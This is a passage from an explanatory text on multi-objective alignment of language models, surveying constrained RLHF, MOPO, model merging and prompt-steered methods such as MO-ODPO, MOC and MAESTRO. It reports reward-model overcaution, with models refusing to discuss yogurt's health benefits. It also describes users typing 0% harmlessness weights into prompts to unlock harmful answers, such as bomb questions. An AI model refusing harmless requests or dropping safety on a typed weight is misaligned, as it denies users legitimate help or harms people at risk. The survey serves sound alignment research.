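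In the earlier wasp example, full instructions without warnings scored 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, treatment from the ground scored 7 and 8, and a refusal scored 2 and 9. Suppose a developer wants the highest average helpfulness that keeps average harmlessness at 6 or more. The usual method trains the policy on a combined score:

helpfulness + λ · (harmlessness − 6)

The multiplier λ starts at zero, can never be negative and changes as training proceeds:

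new λ = old λ + step size · (6 − average harmlessness)

At first only helpfulness counts, so the policy learns to give the full instructions every time. Average harmlessness is then 3, which is below the floor, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.4, treatment from the ground has the highest combined score, so average harmlessness jumps to 8 and λ begins to fall. Ignoring the KL penalty, the solution is to hold λ at 0.4 and give the full instructions 40 per cent of the time and the ground treatment 60 per cent. Harmlessness then averages exactly 6 and helpfulness 7.8.

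A multiplier of 0.4 gives the same ranking of responses as a weighted sum with 71 per cent of the weight on helpfulness and 29 per cent on harmlessness. The policy therefore still trains on one number per response, but the developer sets a requirement and training finds the weights that meet it. The requirement applies only to the average, so four homeowners in ten still get instructions with no warnings.

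The sudden switch at 0.4 may also help explain why such training can be unstable. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that standard methods generally guarantee a good result only when averaged over all the training steps, whereas developers release the model from the last step. In their simplest example, the two quantities that training adjusts spiral away from the solution however small the steps are. Their remedy bases each update on a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the last policy then converges to the solution if the policy can represent every possible probability distribution over responses. For a real network, they prove only that it ends up near the solution.

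The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin. In the wasp example, no policy can average 8 on both objectives, because one that averages 8 for helpfulness reaches at most 5.5 for harmlessness. With both floors set at 8, the multipliers would keep rising until they outweighed every other consideration, and the policy would still miss at least one floor. A single floor of 9.5 for harmlessness would push the policy towards refusing every time, and even constant refusal would score below 9.5. A better algorithm can't fix this, so somebody has to lower a floor.

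### Multi-Objective Preference Optimization

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOPO, a method that works from preference pairs. Like IPO, MOPO maximises a win rate minus a KL penalty, but it does this for one objective and requires a minimum win rate on every other. For example, a policy might maximise its wins for helpfulness while winning at least half its comparisons for harmlessness.

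For given multipliers, MOPO scores a response as its win rate on the main objective plus, for each other objective, its win rate times that objective's multiplier. The policy then learns to imitate responses from the dataset, with more weight on higher-scoring ones. MOPO therefore needs neither a reward model nor the DPO loss.

Errors in the estimated win rates matter more for the floors than for the main objective, because checking a floor requires accurate values, while improving the main objective requires only ranking the responses correctly. MOPO therefore reweights the data to make each constrained objective look worse, within a set limit, and applies the floor to this pessimistic estimate.

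In principle the developer sets the floors, but Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that the right values are unknown in practice. At regular intervals, MOPO makes an earlier version of the policy the new reference policy and resets each floor to a fraction of the level that version reached. This largely avoids impossible floors, since the earlier version already met them. But the floors can fall over time, so they slow a decline without guaranteeing any particular level of safety. If the fraction is 0.9 and the earlier version won 60 per cent of its harmlessness comparisons, the next floor is 54 per cent. If the policy then falls to that floor, the one after is 48.6 per cent.

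The next table shows average rewards for Zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, trained for three objectives. PARM is a competing method that takes the user's weights as input.

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
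| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

With three objectives, MOPO beat MODPO and DPO on all of them, but PARM was more harmless than MOPO. Results with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, were also mixed. On Zephyr, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM. On a Mistral model, MOPO scored 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for PARM.

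Average rewards do not show whether the required minimums were met. This matters because Agnihotri (2025) warns in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis that includes MOPO, that methods based on multipliers often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate. In a separate test with lower and upper limits on response length, MOPO kept the average length within the limits while improving helpfulness, though individual responses could still be too long or too short.

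### Averaging separately trained models

A floor still settles the trade-off before anybody uses the model. Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, postpones the choice. The developer trains one specialist model for each objective, originally with PPO, and the user supplies weights. The parameters of the model that answers are a weighted average:

0.7 · (parameters of the helpfulness model) + 0.3 · (parameters of the harmlessness model)

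The specialist models must share an architecture and a starting point, and the developer has to keep all of them and merge them again for each new weighting of the objectives. No step in training checks whether the merged model makes the intended trade-off.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B, weighting helpfulness and harmlessness equally. An AI judge gave the merged model an average score of 6.18. Two models, each trained for a single objective, scored 6.13 and 7.13, and the paper's own method scored 7.49.

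Merging may work better between models that are already close together. Tsoi and Dönmez trained MODPO models with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For weights in between, they either merged the two nearest models or used the nearest one, and compared the results with a model trained directly at that weight. Excluding the weight of 0.5, the merged models' scores differed from those of the directly trained models by an average of 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmlessness, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 for the nearest models. Merging was the better substitute overall, although it missed badly on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9. Each model came from a single training run.

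### Writing the weights into the prompt

A cheaper approach is to train one model to read the weights. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, do this with a method called MO-ODPO. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and write it at the start of the prompt.
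2. Have the current policy write two answers.
3. Score both answers with a separate reward model for each objective, and add up the scores using the weights.
4. Label the answer with the higher total as preferred, and apply the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the two answers are the full wasp instructions and the refusal. The instructions are preferred when helpfulness has 80 per cent of the weight, and the refusal is preferred when helpfulness has 10 per cent. These labels would contradict each other in a pooled dataset, but here the prompts differ, so the model can learn from both.

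Gupta and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on dialogue and summarisation, generating answers at eleven settings from 0 to 100 per cent. On the two rewards, MO-ODPO's results dominated those of rewarded soups and two other single-model methods, but did not fully dominate those of a version of rewarded soups whose specialists were trained with online DPO. That version reached the highest reward on each single objective but gave worse trade-offs in between, because each specialist did poorly on the objective it was not trained on.

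He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train with PPO instead. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), also writes the weights into the prompt, but it uses them as targets for the average rewards too. Training maximises the weighted reward but also penalises the policy if its average rewards are too far from the weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards should average about 0.8 and 0.2. A model that achieved 0.8 and 0.6 would be better on one objective and no worse on the other, but could still be penalised. He, Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that controllability means matching what the user asked for, so higher rewards are not always better.

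Hypervolume measures coverage of the Pareto front as the size of the region it dominates, relative to a poor reference point. On humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.1 for rewarded soups and 6.7 for rewards-in-context (RiC), which writes target scores into the prompt and trains by imitation. The gap was smaller on harmlessness and helpfulness, where MOC reached 10.2, rewarded soups 8.9 and RiC 9.3. Training a separate model for each set of weights gave 6.8 on the first pair of objectives and 9.0 on the second, but this used only five sets, and fewer points tend to lower the hypervolume.

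A model could achieve a large hypervolume by producing good compromises that don't match the requested weights. He and colleagues therefore also checked whether results came in the same order as the requested weights, using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match. MOC scored 1.00 on both tasks and rewarded soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, so MOC's advantage was mostly in the quality of its compromises. MOC also worked with weights that were not in its training set, though these lay between weights it had been trained on.

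### Training on the weights a model serves worst

Both methods require a choice of which weights to train on. Gupta and colleagues got their best dialogue results by sampling all weights equally often, but for summarisation, favouring the extremes worked better. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) introduces MAESTRO, which instead adjusts the choice during training. It trains one Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that begin, for example, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Before each PPO update, the model answers a few prompts with different weights. MAESTRO then shifts its sampling towards the weights with the lowest weighted scores.

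A user asked the trained model which animals to hunt for fun. With harmlessness set to 0 per cent, the model listed some animals. At 50 per cent, it added advice about local laws and licences, and at 100 per cent, it declined to answer.

The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five runs. "Worst result" is the method's lowest weighted reward across the eleven settings. Bone soups, a variant of rewarded soups, merge models trained on mixed rewards. Panacea sets the preference weights inside the network's layers.

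| Method | Models trained | Hypervolume | Worst result | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 8.8 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone soups | 2 | 9.5 | 0.41 | At least 18.8 |
| RiC | 1 | 6.6 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 1 | 7.7 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 10.6 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of the eleven settings took 102 GPU hours, and Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded its results. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when they scored the same answers with reward models that had played no part in training. (Its hypervolumes are not comparable with MOC's, because the reference points differ.)

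The adaptive sampling explains only part of this success. On HH-RLHF, another dialogue dataset, it improved modestly on the best fixed sampling for harmlessness and helpfulness, and much more for humour and helpfulness. A low score also doesn't always mean the model needs more training, because the best achievable score may be lower for some weights than for others.

The comparison between MAESTRO and MO-ODPO is inconclusive. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on their model, its answers hardly changed with the objective weights, even after further training. They attribute this to their set-up, since the original used a larger model and updated all its parameters. DPO needs each of the two sampled answers to be better on a different objective, because if one is better on both, or they are nearly identical, changing the weights does not usefully change the label.

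All these steerable methods still train on one number per response or one label per pair. MO-ODPO uses the DPO loss, and MOC and MAESTRO use PPO, a policy-gradient method like GRPO. GRPO could probably replace PPO if all the responses in a group had the same weights in their prompt. Otherwise it would be comparing answers to different requests. The weaknesses of DPO, GRPO and the rewards can therefore carry over to a steerable model. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model for harmlessness favoured refusals even to innocent questions.

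### Predicting which objectives conflict

A choice of weights is useful only if the objectives compete. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements taken before MODPO training could predict whether they do. The first is how often the labels for the two objectives conflict. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores when a reward model rates the starting model's answers to a set of prompts. A low conflict rate and a high correlation suggest that one model can improve on both objectives.

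The table compares these measurements with the results after training. Helpfulness is always the other objective.

| Dataset and objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights on helpfulness at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, correctness | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| HelpSteer, complexity | 20% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| HelpSteer, longer answers | 23% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
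| HelpSteer, shorter answers | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 18% | 0.85 | None |
| UltraFeedback, following instructions | 16% | 0.88 | None |
| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 19% | 0.81 | None |

On HelpSteer, where people scored the responses, the measurements were a good guide. For shorter answers, the two measurements disagreed, and the conflict rate predicted the result better. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, both measurements overestimated how compatible the objectives would be after training, at least partly because of the long, repetitive answers described earlier. Because the evidence covers only seven pairs of objectives and one training run per model, the measurements are a quick first check that still needs confirming on the trained model's answers.

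Lee and colleagues similarly counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way. Rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness matched on only 26 per cent of pairs, and steering produced a wide range of compromises. Rankings for two measures of summary quality matched on 44 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, and steering had much less effect. With a different reward model for one of those measures, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting. Even separate models for each setting differed only slightly, so better training would probably not have helped.

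Tsoi and Dönmez call a dial for weighting two objectives "a false choice" when both improve together, as helpfulness and correctness did on HelpSteer. One well-trained model can then serve people who weigh the two differently.

### Who should choose the balance?

Even when objectives conflict, users may not know how to weight them. Agnihotri et al. question what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. A developer could show users sample answers at several settings and let them pick one, since people find it easier to choose among real alternatives, as Roijers et al. noted. He et al. suggest a separate component that turns ordinary requests into weights. Users would not have to choose numbers, but the component would then determine the weights for a request such as "be careful, but don't lecture me".

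Steering also suits private choices better than shared ones. Each homeowner can have a different answer about wasps, but a town council needs one policy for nests in its parks. A steerable model could draft that policy at several settings, but the council would still have to choose one draft or agree on a rule for combining its members' preferences.

Safety is the hardest objective to make adjustable, because the person who sets the weights may not be the person at risk. An example prompt in Lee and colleagues' paper puts "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before a question about making a bomb. A user who can edit those percentages can ask for 0% harmlessness. Tsoi and Dönmez warn of this misuse, and their models gave more harmful answers as the weight on helpfulness rose. A developer could offer only safe settings, but would also have to stop users from typing their own weights into the prompt.

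The formulation that Li and colleagues study already allows weights on some objectives and minimum levels for others. A developer could use it to let users balance helpfulness, brevity and humour while keeping harmlessness above a fixed minimum. That minimum would have to hold at each setting separately, since an average over all users could hide dangerous answers to those who chose the most permissive setting.
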